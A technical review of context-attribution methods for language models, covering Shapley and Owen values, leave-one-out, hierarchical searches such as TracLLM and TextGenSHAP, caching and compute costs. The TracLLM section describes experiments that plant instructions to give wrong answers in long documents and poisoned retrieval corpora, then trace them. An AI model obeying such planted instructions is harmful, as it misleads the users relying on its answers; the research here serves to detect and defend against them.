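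DeltaTrace scores add up to the measured difference, as Shapley values do, but they are not the Shapley values of the prompt. When both inputs to a multiplication change, the method splits their joint effect equally, which is Shapley's rule for two players. But it applies this rule inside individual operations, and chaining these local splits generally does not give the same result as averaging over coalitions of prompt tokens.

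### When the response includes reasoning

Pan and colleagues measured how much written reasoning hides the influence of the prompt, using Qwen-3 8B on a task that required finding several facts in a long text. They applied AttnLRP, a method that passes relevance backward through the network, to the final answer. The reasoning tokens received about 80 percent of the total score, rising to over 90 percent as the reasoning got longer. The share of the key input tokens among the top-scoring tenth of the input fell from 26 percent when the model answered directly to under 10 percent when it reasoned first. The scores may have been right about the last step, since the answer did depend directly on the reasoning, but users could no longer tell from them which parts of the source text mattered.

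To follow the influence further back, each generated sentence has to be treated as both a target and a player for every sentence after it. Suppose the model writes 200 sentences of reasoning, also with 25 tokens each, after the 400-sentence prompt. This gives 99,900 pairs of an earlier sentence and a later generated one, and running the model separately for each pair would take about 99,900 passes. With shared masks, leave-one-out needs 601, because the effect of each deletion on all later sentences can be measured at once. The passes are also longer, so the total is about $1.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations, a little over twice the earlier figure.

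In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) use a method called AttriCoT. It deletes each unit of the prompt and the reasoning in turn, records the average log-probability per token of every remaining output unit, and fits a linear function for each output unit. With single deletions and plain least squares, the fitted coefficients are exactly the leave-one-out scores. A variant also deletes random pairs, which doubles the number of passes.

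The evaluation of AttriCoT used the area under the curve of top-k drops, for $k$ up to 20 percent of the earlier units. AttriCoT scored 231 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Llama. Thought Anchors, an earlier masking method that needs about as many passes, scored 196, and the best result from asking a language model to rank the units was 136. The variant with pairs scored only slightly higher than AttriCoT, at 232. A version that needs less computation, making one full pass and then editing attention weights in a single layer, scored 107. The ordering mostly held across four models and five datasets, though Thought Anchors scored slightly higher for one model on logic puzzles.

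Shapley values over the reasoning would be harder to get from shared masks. A pass that deletes a sentence cannot score that sentence as a target, so AttriCoT leaves the pass out of that target's fit. With single deletions, each target loses one pass. But if random masks delete half the sentences, each target loses half its passes, and the software needs about twice as many masks for the same amount of data. Each target also has its own game, because the players for the tenth reasoning sentence are the prompt and the nine reasoning sentences before it.

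### Chaining the steps with attribution graphs

Sentence-to-sentence scores have to be combined to measure how much the prompt contributed to the final answer. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, combine them into one attribution with a method called CAGE. It can use any existing method that scores all the earlier text for each generated unit. CAGE sets negative scores to zero, then divides each unit's incoming scores by their sum so that they add up to 1. The result is a graph in which every arrow leads from earlier text to later text, with a weight between 0 and 1.

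The influence of a prompt sentence on the answer is the sum over all paths between them, where each path contributes the product of its weights. If $A$ is the matrix of weights, with zeros in the prompt's own rows, the matrix of total influence is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

The sum is finite because no path can go back to earlier text. Solving for $Y$ takes far less computation than the model runs that fill in $A$.

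In the earlier example of a man's birth year and age, suppose passage A gives his birth year and passage B gives the date of an event. The model's first sentence states the birth year, with weights of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B. Its second sentence states his age at the event, with weights of 0.7 on the first sentence, 0.3 on B and 0 on A. (These weights are invented.) An attribution that counts only direct influence gives A no credit for the age. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the results for each passage gives A $0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$ and B $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37$.

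Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct attribution on Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models of 4 and 8 billion, using five underlying methods. One test used arithmetic word problems padded with the sentence "Unrelated sentence." They measured the fraction of original sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 percent on average. With single-sentence deletion on Qwen 3 4B, the fraction rose from 0.19 to 0.44. This measure rests on the untested assumption that the model relies on every original sentence about equally. The filler is also easy to discount because it is labeled as unrelated.

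The deletion tests are better evidence because they measure the model's behavior. Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and tracked how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons across the word problems, a question-answering dataset and a task of listing facts from the prompt. The gains averaged 11 to 16 percent, but some were tiny, such as a change from 0.185 to 0.184.

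Setting negative scores to zero during normalization removes any record of text that made the output less likely. In the earlier example of a contract and its amendment, the amendment's score of −0.90 would become zero. Rescaling each unit's shares to add up to 1 also hides how strongly the unit depended on anything, so a stock phrase that the model would have written regardless passes on as much credit as a sentence taken straight from the prompt. Walker and Ewetz relaxed both rules. With deletion scores on Qwen 3 8B, the area under the probability curve, where lower is better, rose from 0.186 to 0.214, compared with 0.241 for direct attribution. In their examples, some values grew out of control and others flipped sign from step to step.

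For these reasons, CAGE would not produce Shapley values even if the underlying scores were exact Shapley values. It also can't show how the model would have reasoned without a given passage, because all the scores come from the reasoning the model actually wrote. Finding that out would require regenerating the reasoning with the passage removed.

Pan and colleagues object that CAGE needs too much computation for long contexts and works only on whole sentences. Their method, FlashTrace, treats a span of output as one target by summing its internal vectors. It then uses the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights for a second step back toward the prompt. FlashTrace took under 20 seconds for a 5,000-token span, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest alternative they tested. Its scores measure how much of each token's internal representation flows into the target, and they are not Shapley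 values either.

Merging tokens loses a little accuracy. On a multi-step question-answering dataset, FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds and a version that traced every reasoning token separately took 11.2 seconds, but the slower version did about 10 percent better on one deletion measure and 6 percent better on another. Liang and colleagues avoid the chain by scoring the reasoning and the answer together as one target. On 48 questions that each required several facts, DeltaTrace found all the supporting facts in 41, FlashTrace in 36 and AttnLRP in 42. Scoring everything together also credits prompt text that only influenced a dead end in the reasoning.

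*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends the tracing of indirect influence to the reasoning of models that read both images and text, and *Tokengeist* (2026) extends it to conversations with AI agents, working back turn by turn.

### Time, memory and fees

An operation count is only a rough guide to how long the user will wait. Masked prompts don't depend on one another, so software can run them in parallel. The 19.4 GPU-hours for 100 permutations would take about 2.4 hours on eight GPUs and 18 minutes on 64, if the chips kept up the assumed speed. Liu and colleagues report measured GPU-seconds alongside their theoretical operation counts.

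When the model regenerates its answers, writing 200 tokens after a 5,000-token coalition adds only about 4 percent to the operations, but it takes about 200 sequential steps. Each step has to read all the weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes for this model at 16-bit precision. Running many masked prompts in one batch lets them share each read. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) found by measurement that each step of a batch uses a shared amount of energy, mostly to read the weights, plus an additional amount for each request.

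Memory limits the size of these batches. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which scores a model's internal components, notes that when a method needs thousands of passes, they don't all fit in memory at once, so the software must process them in groups. Methods that use the model's internals can need far more memory for a single prompt. Storing every attention weight for the 10,000-token example would take about a terabyte. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients ran out of memory on most samples of a long-context benchmark, even with 400 gigabytes available. Liang and colleagues recompute intermediate results in small blocks instead of storing them. With an 8-billion-parameter model, DeltaTrace peaked at 18.8 gigabytes and FlashTrace at 21.5, and both took about the same time.

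Someone who uses a model through a paid interface doesn't see any of this and pays by the token. At an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens, leave-one-out on the 400 sentences costs about $4, and 100 permutations cost about $200. With tokens instead of sentences as players, 100 permutations cost about $5,000. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. At $5 per million output tokens, regenerating a 200-token answer in each of the 39,902 runs would add $40 to the $200. The fee would rise by 20 percent for about 4 percent more computation.

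## Scoring larger units first: sentences, passages and hierarchical search

Scoring the 10,000-token prompt by sentence instead of by token cuts the fee for 100 permutations from about $5,000 to $200, and larger units cut it further. The table shows GPU time for the same 70-billion-parameter model, assuming 7,500 words, five sentences per paragraph and eight paragraphs per document.

| Players | Number | Leave-one-out | 100 permutations | Exact enumeration |
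|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10,000 | 9.7 hours | 486 hours | – |
| Words | 7,500 | 7.3 hours | 365 hours | – |
| Sentences | 400 | 23 minutes | 19.4 hours | – |
| Paragraphs | 80 | 4.7 minutes | 3.8 hours | – |
| Documents | 10 | 35 seconds | 26 minutes | 30 minutes |

With ten documents, sampling 100 permutations takes 902 runs and exact enumeration takes 1,024, so there is little reason to sample. With five, enumeration needs 32 coalitions, or about a minute on one GPU. But enumeration takes 16 GPU-hours with 15 players and 510 with 20.

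The choice of players also determines what the scores explain. A document's score shows which source mattered, but if the document is 1,000 tokens long, the reader still has to find the relevant sentence. Token scores divide the credit for a single date among several fragments that mean little on their own. It isn't clear that readers want the finer detail. In the survey by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, 56.2 percent of participants preferred highlighting below the sentence level, which was not a statistically significant majority.

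Scores at one level don't determine the scores at another. Suppose passages A and B of the contract example are in one document and C is in a second. The first document contains everything the model needs, so when the documents are the players, the first gets 1 and the second gets 0. Adding up the passages' Shapley values would instead give the documents 5/6 and 1/6.

### Risk headings as players

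Chen and Guo's July 2026 study of financial filings uses few enough players to enumerate every coalition. They asked GPT-5.2 to rate the risk described in a company's annual filing from 0 to 10, and treated each heading in the risk section as a player. Silicon Valley Bank's filing for 2022, the year before the bank collapsed, has six headings over about 20 pages, which makes 64 coalitions. The average rating over 30 repetitions was 10.0. Credit risks accounted for 4.04 of this, market and liquidity risks for 2.75, and general risk factors for 0.22. Each calculation took about ten seconds.

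However, GPT-5.2 produced all 64 scores in those ten seconds in a single reply to a prompt containing the whole risk section, rather than processing the text of each combination separately. The scores are therefore the model's estimates of how it would rate each combination, and they may differ from the ratings it would give if it received only that text. The prompt also includes an instruction to score boilerplate as zero, which probably explains part of the low score for general risk factors.

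For the shoe company Crocs, Chen and Guo measured how risk changed between the 2020 and 2021 filings, this time with a separate call for each coalition. The 64 calls took 2 minutes and 9 seconds. Asking for all the scores in one reply had not worked, because once GPT-5.2 rated one year riskier overall, it gave every coalition the same sign. With separate calls, the heading on the economy scored −0.70 as pandemic risks eased, while financial and accounting risks scored 2.80. Because the single-reply method failed on Crocs, there is reason to distrust its scores for the banks.

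The study also shows that the scores depend on the choice of headings. Under Wells Fargo's own seven headings, credit risks scored 2.16 out of 10. To compare the two banks, Chen and Guo sorted both filings under six common headings. This moved part of the mortgage section under credit, and the score for credit risks rose to 3.18.

### The Owen value

In 1977, the game theorist Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value to players who belong to groups. The *Owen value* divides credit first among the groups and then among the members of each group. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to text, where documents contain sentences and sentences contain words.

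Like the Shapley value, the Owen value averages marginal contributions over random orders, but it uses only the orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another. Suppose there are $m$ groups and player $i$ belongs to a group $G$ with $g$ members. Let $H$ be a set of other groups, all of whose players are present, and let $T$ be a set of other members of $G$. The Owen value of $i$ is

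$$\psi_i = \sum_{H}\sum_{T} \frac{|H|!\,(m-|H|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|T|!\,(g-|T|-1)!}{g!}\,\bigl[v(H \cup T \cup \{i\}) - v(H \cup T)\bigr].$$

The first fraction is Shapley's weight for the groups, and the second is Shapley's weight inside the group. The values within a group add up to the Shapley value the group would get as a single player.

In the contract example, if A and B are in one document and C is in another, four orders remain, ABC, BAC, CAB and CBA. B completes the answer in the first and A in the other three, so the Owen values are 3/4 for A, 1/4 for B and 0 for C. If B and C share a document instead, A gets 1/2, and B and C get 1/4 each. The ordinary Shapley values are 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. So C's score can be 0, 1/6 or 1/4 for the same text and model, depending only on where the document boundaries fall.

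The Owen value also needs far fewer coalitions, because at most one group is partly present at a time. For 100 sentences split evenly among ten documents, an exact calculation needs about 5.2 million coalitions, compared with $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ for the Shapley value. That is still too many to run through a large model, so practical methods sample the orders and avoid splitting most groups.

### Splitting only the important parts

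TextGenSHAP first adds whole documents in random orders and scores them. It then selects the documents whose scores pass a threshold, which Enouen and colleagues set at 10 or 30 percent. In a second set of random orders, it still adds the unselected documents whole but adds the selected ones piece by piece, in random order. The experiments used passages, sentences and words as the three levels.

The method adds units in the same orders as the Owen value but scores them slightly differently. The model generates an answer after each addition, and whenever the answer changes, the unit just added gets a point toward the new answer. The method subtracts nothing for the old answer, so an answer that appears, disappears and reappears within one order earns two points, and its scores can add up to more than the total effect.

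Enouen and colleagues tested TextGenSHAP on questions with ten documents each, using two of Google's T5 models and 100 permutations. Ordinary sampling took 12 to 20 hours per question on one GPU. TextGenSHAP took about an hour or less, partly because it stores the answers seen so far and checks in a single step whether the model would give one of them again. The model then writes out only new answers token by token. With ten permutations, TextGenSHAP cut the time for the larger model from about two hours to five minutes.

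Using fewer permutations made little difference when the scores were used to reorder retrieved passages. The test on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, used the area under the recall curve to measure how many relevant passages were near the top. This rose from 84.2 for the search engine's own order to 87.5 with ten permutations and 88.5 with 100. But sorting by the model's attention weights gave 88.4, so this test provides little evidence about whether the scores are good estimates of Shapley or Owen values.

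MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, also starts with larger units. It scores sentences, splits the most important ones into phrases or words, and then scores the resulting mix of units. In the summarization tests, it split up to three sentences per text. It chose those with scores that were large in absolute value, so they could include sentences that made the output much less likely. For question answering, it split only the top sentence.

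MExGen limits the number of runs at each level by removing only a few units at a time. One version fits a linear model to ten masks per unit, each removing at most three units. Another, L-SHAP, removes a unit together with at most two others, all within two positions of it. Unlike an exact Shapley calculation, L-SHAP never tests a nearly empty prompt. If passages B and C are ten sentences apart, L-SHAP never removes them together, so both score zero, as they do under leave-one-out.

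Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the default text method of a widely used software library, giving both about the same number of model calls. They removed each method's top-ranked tokens, up to 20 percent of the total, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting drops. MExGen's linear version did better on all five combinations of model and dataset. Its largest lead was 14.7 to 10.7, and its smallest was 31.7 to 30.7. Leave-one-out scoring on MExGen's units also beat PartitionSHAP on three of the five, which suggests that some of the gain came from splitting the text at sentence and phrase boundaries rather than from the scoring method.

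### TracLLM's search

TextGenSHAP and MExGen keep the unselected text in the game as whole units. TracLLM, from Wang and colleagues, deletes it. The user chooses a number $K$ of passages to find, five by default. The search halves the text repeatedly until there are more than $K$ groups, scores each group, keeps the best $K$ and drops the rest from the prompt. It then splits each remaining group in half and repeats until every group is a single passage. (AttriBoT's search also goes from paragraphs to sentences, but it has only those two levels.)

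With 200 passages and $K = 5$, the first round scores eight groups of 25. The search keeps five groups and splits each in two, so the next round scores ten groups of 12 or 13. The groups shrink to single passages by the sixth round. If each round uses 20 permutations, the search takes about 1,050 runs, compared with 3,982 for scoring all 200 passages directly. The runs also get shorter as the search discards text. In total, the model processes as much text as about 180 full prompts, compared with about 1,990 for the direct method.

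TracLLM's scores are not Shapley values, because Wang and colleagues changed the calculation in two ways to find influential passages more reliably. One change is to average only the largest 20 percent of a group's marginal contributions. They reasoned that a passage which completes a chain of facts shows its importance only in the orders where the other facts are already present. Over all orders of the contract game, this rule gives A a score of 1 and B and C 0.83 each, which is considerably higher for the duplicated evidence than its Shapley values. The scores add up to 2.67 instead of 1.

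The other change is to run the search three times with different scoring methods. The first uses the Shapley-style average just described, the second uses leave-one-out, and the third uses the probability of the output when the group is the only text in the prompt. Each passage's final score is the highest of its three scores, after the leave-one-out score is doubled because it tends to be smaller.

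### How well TracLLM finds planted text

Most of the tests used planted text, so that the passages responsible for the model's answer were known. Wang and colleagues took 100 long documents from each of three collections: MuSiQue (Wikipedia paragraphs), NarrativeQA (stories) and QMSum (meeting transcripts). The average document length ranged from 10,600 to 18,400 words across the collections. At five random places in each document, they inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer, and they divided the text into 100-word passages. When Llama 3.1 8B gave that answer, each method selected the five passages it ranked as most responsible. Precision is the fraction of those five that contained planted text.

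| Method | Precision, MuSiQue | Precision, NarrativeQA | Precision, QMSum | Seconds per output, NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 464 |
| ContextCite, 500 masks | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 648 |
| Shapley, 5 permutations | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1,043 |
| Shapley, 20 permutations | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 4,280 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 645 |

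TracLLM matched Shapley sampling with 20 permutations in about a seventh of the time on NarrativeQA. (The paper's text gives slightly different timings, 652 and 4,564 seconds.) The advantage grows with length. In a single test on 40,000 words, Shapley sampling took 18 times as long. Leave-one-out did badly because the instruction appeared five times, so removing one copy had little effect while the other four remained.

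TracLLM's recall, the fraction of passages with planted text that it found, was between 0.77 and 0.84. Perfect recall was often impossible because TracLLM could name only five passages and there were more than five to find. An instruction that crosses the boundary between two passages counts as two planted passages.

Testing each passage alone did just as well in about five seconds, because one copy of the instruction was enough to mislead the model. TracLLM's extra computation helps when the answer depends on several passages in combination. In one test, a planted text said that Bob's favorite phrase was "No idea" and another told the model to output Bob's favorite phrase. TracLLM found 95 percent of such passages, while testing each passage alone found 14 percent. This test used GPT-4o mini and compared the wording of its answers because the log-probability of a fixed response was not available.

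A second group of tests used a question-answering system that retrieved 50 texts per question from collections containing planted false documents. TracLLM's precision was 0.89 on Natural Questions, 0.80 on HotpotQA and 0.78 on MS-MARCO, and it took 96 to 144 seconds per output. Shapley sampling with 20 permutations did about as well but took roughly twice as long. TracLLM saves less time here because there are only 50 texts to prune.

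Finding planted text doesn't prove that the scores are accurate, but Wang and colleagues also checked the effect on the model. With three copies of the instruction in each MuSiQue document, removing the five passages that TracLLM identified reduced the attack's success rate from 77 percent to 3 percent. They also tested a real case, in which a Google search answer had recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. TracLLM correctly identified the joke about glue among the 303 comments in the Reddit thread behind the answer.

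In repeats of the MuSiQue test with different units, paragraphs gave a precision of 0.57 and a recall of 0.99, 100-word passages gave 0.84 and 0.70, and sentences gave 0.72 and 0.54. The scores differ partly because the method always names five units. The paragraph figures imply that only about three paragraphs per document contained planted text, so about two of the five named had to be wrong. Removing the five named units cut the attack's success rate to between 1 and 4 percent at every unit size.

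### When pruning discards the evidence

Deleting low-scoring groups is safe only if later steps of the search don't depend on their text. Suppose A, B and C from the contract example are in three different groups out of eight, and the search keeps the five groups with the highest leave-one-out scores. A's group scores 1, but B's and C's groups score zero, as do the five groups of irrelevant text. If the search breaks ties at random, it discards both dates one time in seven. A then scores zero too, because the model can't produce the answer from the remaining text with or without A, and the final five passages are arbitrary.

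Keeping six groups instead of five reduces the chance of losing both dates to one in 21. According to Wang and colleagues, computation grows in proportion to the number of groups kept. Precision also falls, because the final list has more places than there are relevant passages.

Scoring the groups by Shapley value is a better remedy, because it gives B's and C's groups 1/6 each and the irrelevant groups zero. But for ten groups, 20 permutations take 182 runs, while leave-one-out takes 11. Using fewer permutations is risky because B completes the answer in only one order out of six. A sample of five permutations includes no such order 40 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a sample of 20.

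A search that uses exact Shapley values can still discard duplicated evidence. Wang and colleagues prove that such a search finds every relevant passage if $K$ is at least the number of relevant passages and the output requires either all of them or any one of them. The contract example fits neither case, because the model needs A and one of the two dates. If A and B are in the same group, the model can answer from that group alone. C's group then has a Shapley value of zero, and the search may discard it. The search can still find A and B, which is enough to explain the answer, but someone who wants to delete every source of the date would miss C.

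Running the search again can find some of the missing copies. Wang and colleagues remove the five passages found, check whether the model still gives the same output, and search again if it does. With ten copies of the planted instruction, this took 2.11 searches on average and found 80 percent of the planted passages. It would not find C, though, because removing A and B changes the answer, so the procedure stops before looking for another date.

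Another option is to put duplicates in the same group. If B and C are together, removing their group destroys the answer, so the group gets a leave-one-out score of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/2. The software must first detect the duplicates, for example by clustering similar documents, and it may miss a copy that states the date in different words. It must also keep treating the pair as one player, because splitting it would bring back the original problem.

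Grouping can also hide passages that have opposite effects. In the earlier example of a contract and its amendment, the contract scored 1.99 for the answer "30" and the amendment −0.90, so a group containing both would score about 1.1. If the amendment had been as strong as the contract, the group would have scored zero, and the search might have discarded the two most influential documents in the prompt. Keeping more groups or using exact Shapley values would not reliably prevent this, because the group's total effect would actually be zero. Starting with smaller groups would make this less likely but would require more runs in the first round.

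The search could instead keep every rejected group in the game as a single player, as TextGenSHAP does with its unselected documents. Then A would keep its score when the search stopped splitting the groups with the dates. But the number of players would grow from 8 in the first round to 33 in the last, and the runs would no longer get shorter. For the 200-passage prompt, the total would rise from about 180 full-length passes to about 1,170, more than half the number needed to score every passage directly.

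## Reusing computation between masked prompts

Software can reuse results from earlier runs to save computation without changing the scores, whereas larger units and pruned searches save runs by changing the cooperative game. Two kinds of caching allow this reuse. *Coalition caching* stores each coalition's value $v(S)$, so that no coalition has to run twice. *Prefix caching* uses the key-value cache described earlier to start a run partway through a prompt when an earlier prompt began the same way.

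### Storing the value of each coalition

An exact Shapley calculation uses each coalition's result $d$ times, once for each of the $d$ players. The llmSHAP software by Naudot and colleagues runs the model once per coalition and reuses the stored result, which reduces the number of runs from $d \cdot 2^d$ to $2^d$. With ten players, it makes 1,024 calls instead of 10,240.

Storing the results also restores efficiency when the model samples its answers. Without a cache, the sum of the scores adds and subtracts the value of each coalition $S$, other than the empty and full ones, with the same total weight $|S|!\,(d-|S|)!/d!$ but different draws, which leaves a random remainder. If the random error in each draw has standard deviation $\sigma$, the remainder's standard deviation is $\sigma$ with three players and about $\sigma/2$ with ten.

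Caching the draws doesn't make any individual score less accurate. Each player's score uses every coalition exactly once, so it averages over the same number of independent draws with or without the cache. The cache only correlates the errors in different players' scores, so they cancel when the scores are summed.

Naudot and colleagues warn that stored results can make the model look less random than it is in use. Someone who empties the cache and repeats the calculation will get different scores. Averaging several answers per coalition reduces this noise, but efficiency still fails if the software draws a new batch each time it uses $v(S)$. Storing the average reduces the noise and preserves efficiency, but it requires several calls per coalition.

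### The sliding window

Even with the cache, llmSHAP still needs $2^d$ calls, so it also offers the sliding window described earlier. A window of $w$ players that moves one player at a time takes about $2^w(d-w+1)$ calls. A window of one player gives leave-one-out scores, and a window of all $d$ gives Shapley values.

Anything in between breaks both efficiency and symmetry. Naudot and colleagues show this with a game of four players, in which $v$ is 1 for the coalitions $ab$ and $bc$, 2 for all four players, and 0 otherwise. Players $a$ and $c$ are interchangeable. With a window of two, the published scores add up to 5/4 instead of 2, and $a$ scores twice as much as $c$. However, that calculation removes the players outside the window, while the algorithm in the same paper keeps them. Following the algorithm gives a sum of 13/4:

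| Method | a | b | c | d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| Window of two, others removed (published figures) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 5/4 |
| Window of two, others kept (the algorithm) | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 13/4 |

The conclusion holds in both versions, but the error changes direction. The algorithm's totals are likely to be too high when players contribute more together than separately, as they do here.

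Naudot and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which GPT-4.1 mini was given a patient's symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. The symptoms were the players, and $v$ was the similarity between the embeddings of the new answer and the original one. They used cosine similarity to compare each method's scores with Shapley values computed without a cache. As the number of symptoms changed, this similarity varied least for Shapley values computed with a cache, more for a window of three, and most for leave-one-out scores. In timings with 4 to 10 symptoms, averaged over two runs each, the running time of both exact methods grew exponentially, while that of the other two grew roughly linearly with the number of symptoms.

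This is weak evidence about accuracy. The reference contains as much sampling noise as the cached scores, so any gap between them is noise rather than approximation error. Cosine similarity can also be high even when individual scores are wrong. In the contract game, leave-one-out gives both copies of the signing date a score of zero, yet its scores have a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the Shapley values.

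### When coalitions repeat

A cache helps only when a coalition repeats, which is rare in permutation sampling with many players. With 400 sentences and 100 random orders, about 23 of the 39,902 runs would be repeats, and nearly all of those would have just one sentence present or just one missing. With ten documents, 100 orders take 902 runs but produce only about 480 different coalitions, so a cache nearly halves the number of runs.

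Coalitions repeat more often when someone computes several related attributions. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 language models by their contributions to a joint answer, under 19 rules about which orders of adding models should count most. Evaluating one coalition took 320 model calls. Storing the results and reusing sampled orders from one rule to the next cut the number of distinct evaluations by a factor of 5.4.

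In some games, one pool of sampled answers is enough to compute the values of many coalitions. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, treat the ambiguous phrases in a question as players. A coalition is a set of clarified phrases, and $v$ measures how much clarifying them reduces uncertainty about the answer. With five phrases and two readings of each, there are 32 fully clarified questions. The method samples answers only for these and averages over the readings of any phrase left unclear. Sampling separately for every version of the question, including those with unclear phrases, would take 243 prompts.

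On AmbiEnt, a benchmark of ambiguous sentences, the resulting Shapley values gave an ambiguous input a higher total score than a clear one 78 percent of the time. Leave-one-out scores did so 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. But the pooling works only because an unclear phrase stands for a mixture of its readings. A prompt with a missing passage isn't a mixture of prompts that contain the passage, so the model has to be run on it separately.

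### Reusing the opening of a prompt

When each coalition is new, its text may still begin like an earlier one. Suppose a prompt has 100 passages and the software has stored the keys and values for all of them. To test the removal of passage 30, it can reuse the first 29 and process the last 70. Removing passage 1 leaves nothing to reuse, and removing passage 100 leaves nothing to recompute except the question and the response. In Liu and colleagues' notation, with $P$ parameters and $T$ tokens per passage, the total for leave-one-out is

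$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} 2PT(d-i) = PTd(d-1),$$

which is half of the $2PTd(d-1)$ operations needed without reuse. For the 400-sentence prompt, the time on one GPU falls from 23 minutes to about 12. In their experiments, the measured speedup was 1.6 rather than 2.

Reuse saves a smaller share of the computation on very long prompts, because later tokens attend to more of the prompt and need recomputing more often. Across all deletions, reuse saves an average of half the computation that is proportional to length, but only a third of the attention computation. For the million-token prompt, it would reduce leave-one-out from 40,000 GPU-hours to about 26,000.

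Permutation sampling benefits about as much. Each step inserts one new player into the text, and everything before that point is the same as in the previous step. The insertion point is equally likely to be anywhere, so the software recomputes about half the text on average. For 100 permutations of the 400 sentences, this would cut the computation from 19.4 GPU-hours to about 9.7. The steps within one permutation then have to run in sequence, but different permutations can still run in parallel.

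The computation saved by reuse depends on the order in which the players join. If they join in the order of the text, each step adds one passage at the end, and the whole permutation takes no more context computation than one full pass. Reuse saves nothing in the reverse order, because every step changes the beginning. The Shapley value requires all orders to be equally likely, so we can't sample mostly orders close to that of the text to save computation.

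### Random masks share little text

Regression methods usually draw each mask independently, so prefix caching saves almost no computation. If each mask keeps each passage with probability 1/2, there are $2^j$ equally likely ways to keep or remove the first $j$ passages. Many masks share an opening while $2^j$ is much smaller than the number of masks $m$, but most have a unique opening once $2^j$ exceeds $m$. Masks therefore tend to share only about the first $\log_2 m$ passages, which is about 10 for 1,000 masks.

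With 100 passages, the software can therefore share work on roughly the first ten and has to process the other 90 separately for nearly every mask. Counting the distinct openings at each length gives an expected saving of 8.9 percent of the context computation, and achieving it requires sorting the masks so that similar openings run consecutively. Doubling the number of masks extends the shared part by only one passage. For 802 masks over 400 sentences, the saving is about 2 percent.

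Masks that remove only a few players allow more reuse. If a mask removes $q$ players at random positions, the text before the first removed player is about $1/(q+1)$ of the prompt and matches the full prompt. The masks in MExGen's linear version remove at most three units, so reuse would save between a quarter and a half of the computation.

Exact enumeration gains the most, because its masks include every possible opening. If the software works through the masks in sorted order, it processes only one more passage for each new coalition, for a total of $2^d - 1$ passages instead of $d \cdot 2^{d-1}$. Not counting the question and the response, as before, the time for exact Shapley values would fall from 30 minutes to about 6 for the prompt with ten documents, and from 16 hours to about 2 with 15 documents.

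One could also design masks that share more text. For example, combining 30 versions of the first 50 passages with 30 versions of the last 50 gives 900 masks, and the software processes the first half only 30 times. But 30 versions of each half are too few to separate the effects of its 50 passages, no matter how many masks reuse those versions.

A simpler step is to put the fixed text first, since every run can reuse the computation for text before the first removable passage. Lee, Yoon and Lee place the question at the start and the varying clarifications at the end for this reason. A user could also move the question ahead of the retrieved passages, but the model might then answer differently, and the scores would apply to the rearranged prompt rather than the original.

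### Why later text needs recomputing

Also reusing the stored keys and values for the text after a removed passage would save far more computation. This would be almost exact in the first layer, where a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. From the second layer on, they also depend on earlier text, through attention in the preceding layers.

Suppose passage 1 contains "The contract was signed on 3 June" and passage 2 contains "It expires thirty days after that date." When the model reads both, the stored vectors for "that date" may represent 3 June. If the software deletes passage 1 but reuses the vectors for passage 2, the model may still give the expiry date, and passage 1 will then score too low. In effect, the score measures only a passage's direct influence on the question and the response, and misses any influence through later passages.

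The software can't subtract the deleted passage's contribution afterward. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference*, a 2026 paper on choosing which stored entries to discard to save memory, points out that an attention layer adds the contributions of individual entries together, and they can't be separated after that. The size of the error from reusing the stored entries depends on how much the later text drew on the deleted passage. It is probably small for unrelated search results and large for a story or a contract, where later sentences often refer to earlier ones.

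The model can also process each passage separately, so that no passage's stored state depends on another. *PICASO* (2025) does this with Mamba2-2.7B, a state-space model, which condenses its input into a fixed-size state. To compute a leave-one-out score, the method merges the stored states of all passages except one. On MS MARCO, this was faster than processing the concatenated text and identified relevant passages more precisely. However, the scores apply to a model that processes passages separately, so they don't explain an answer from a model that processed them in sequence.

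### AttriBoT

Liu and colleagues combine prefix caching with three other techniques in AttriBoT, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. All of them approximate leave-one-out scores. (A sketching method from Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, also targets these scores but reduces the number of runs instead.)

The first technique scores paragraphs before sentences. It removes each paragraph in turn, keeps only the few with the highest scores, and computes sentence scores in the shortened prompt. This assumes that the effect of removing a whole paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one at a time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, the two quantities had a correlation of 0.97 for Llama 3.1 70B. But usually only a few sentences in a prompt matter, and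 a few large values can produce a high correlation even if the assumption fails elsewhere. It fails for a paragraph that contains both copies of the contract's signing date, because removing either copy alone has no effect.

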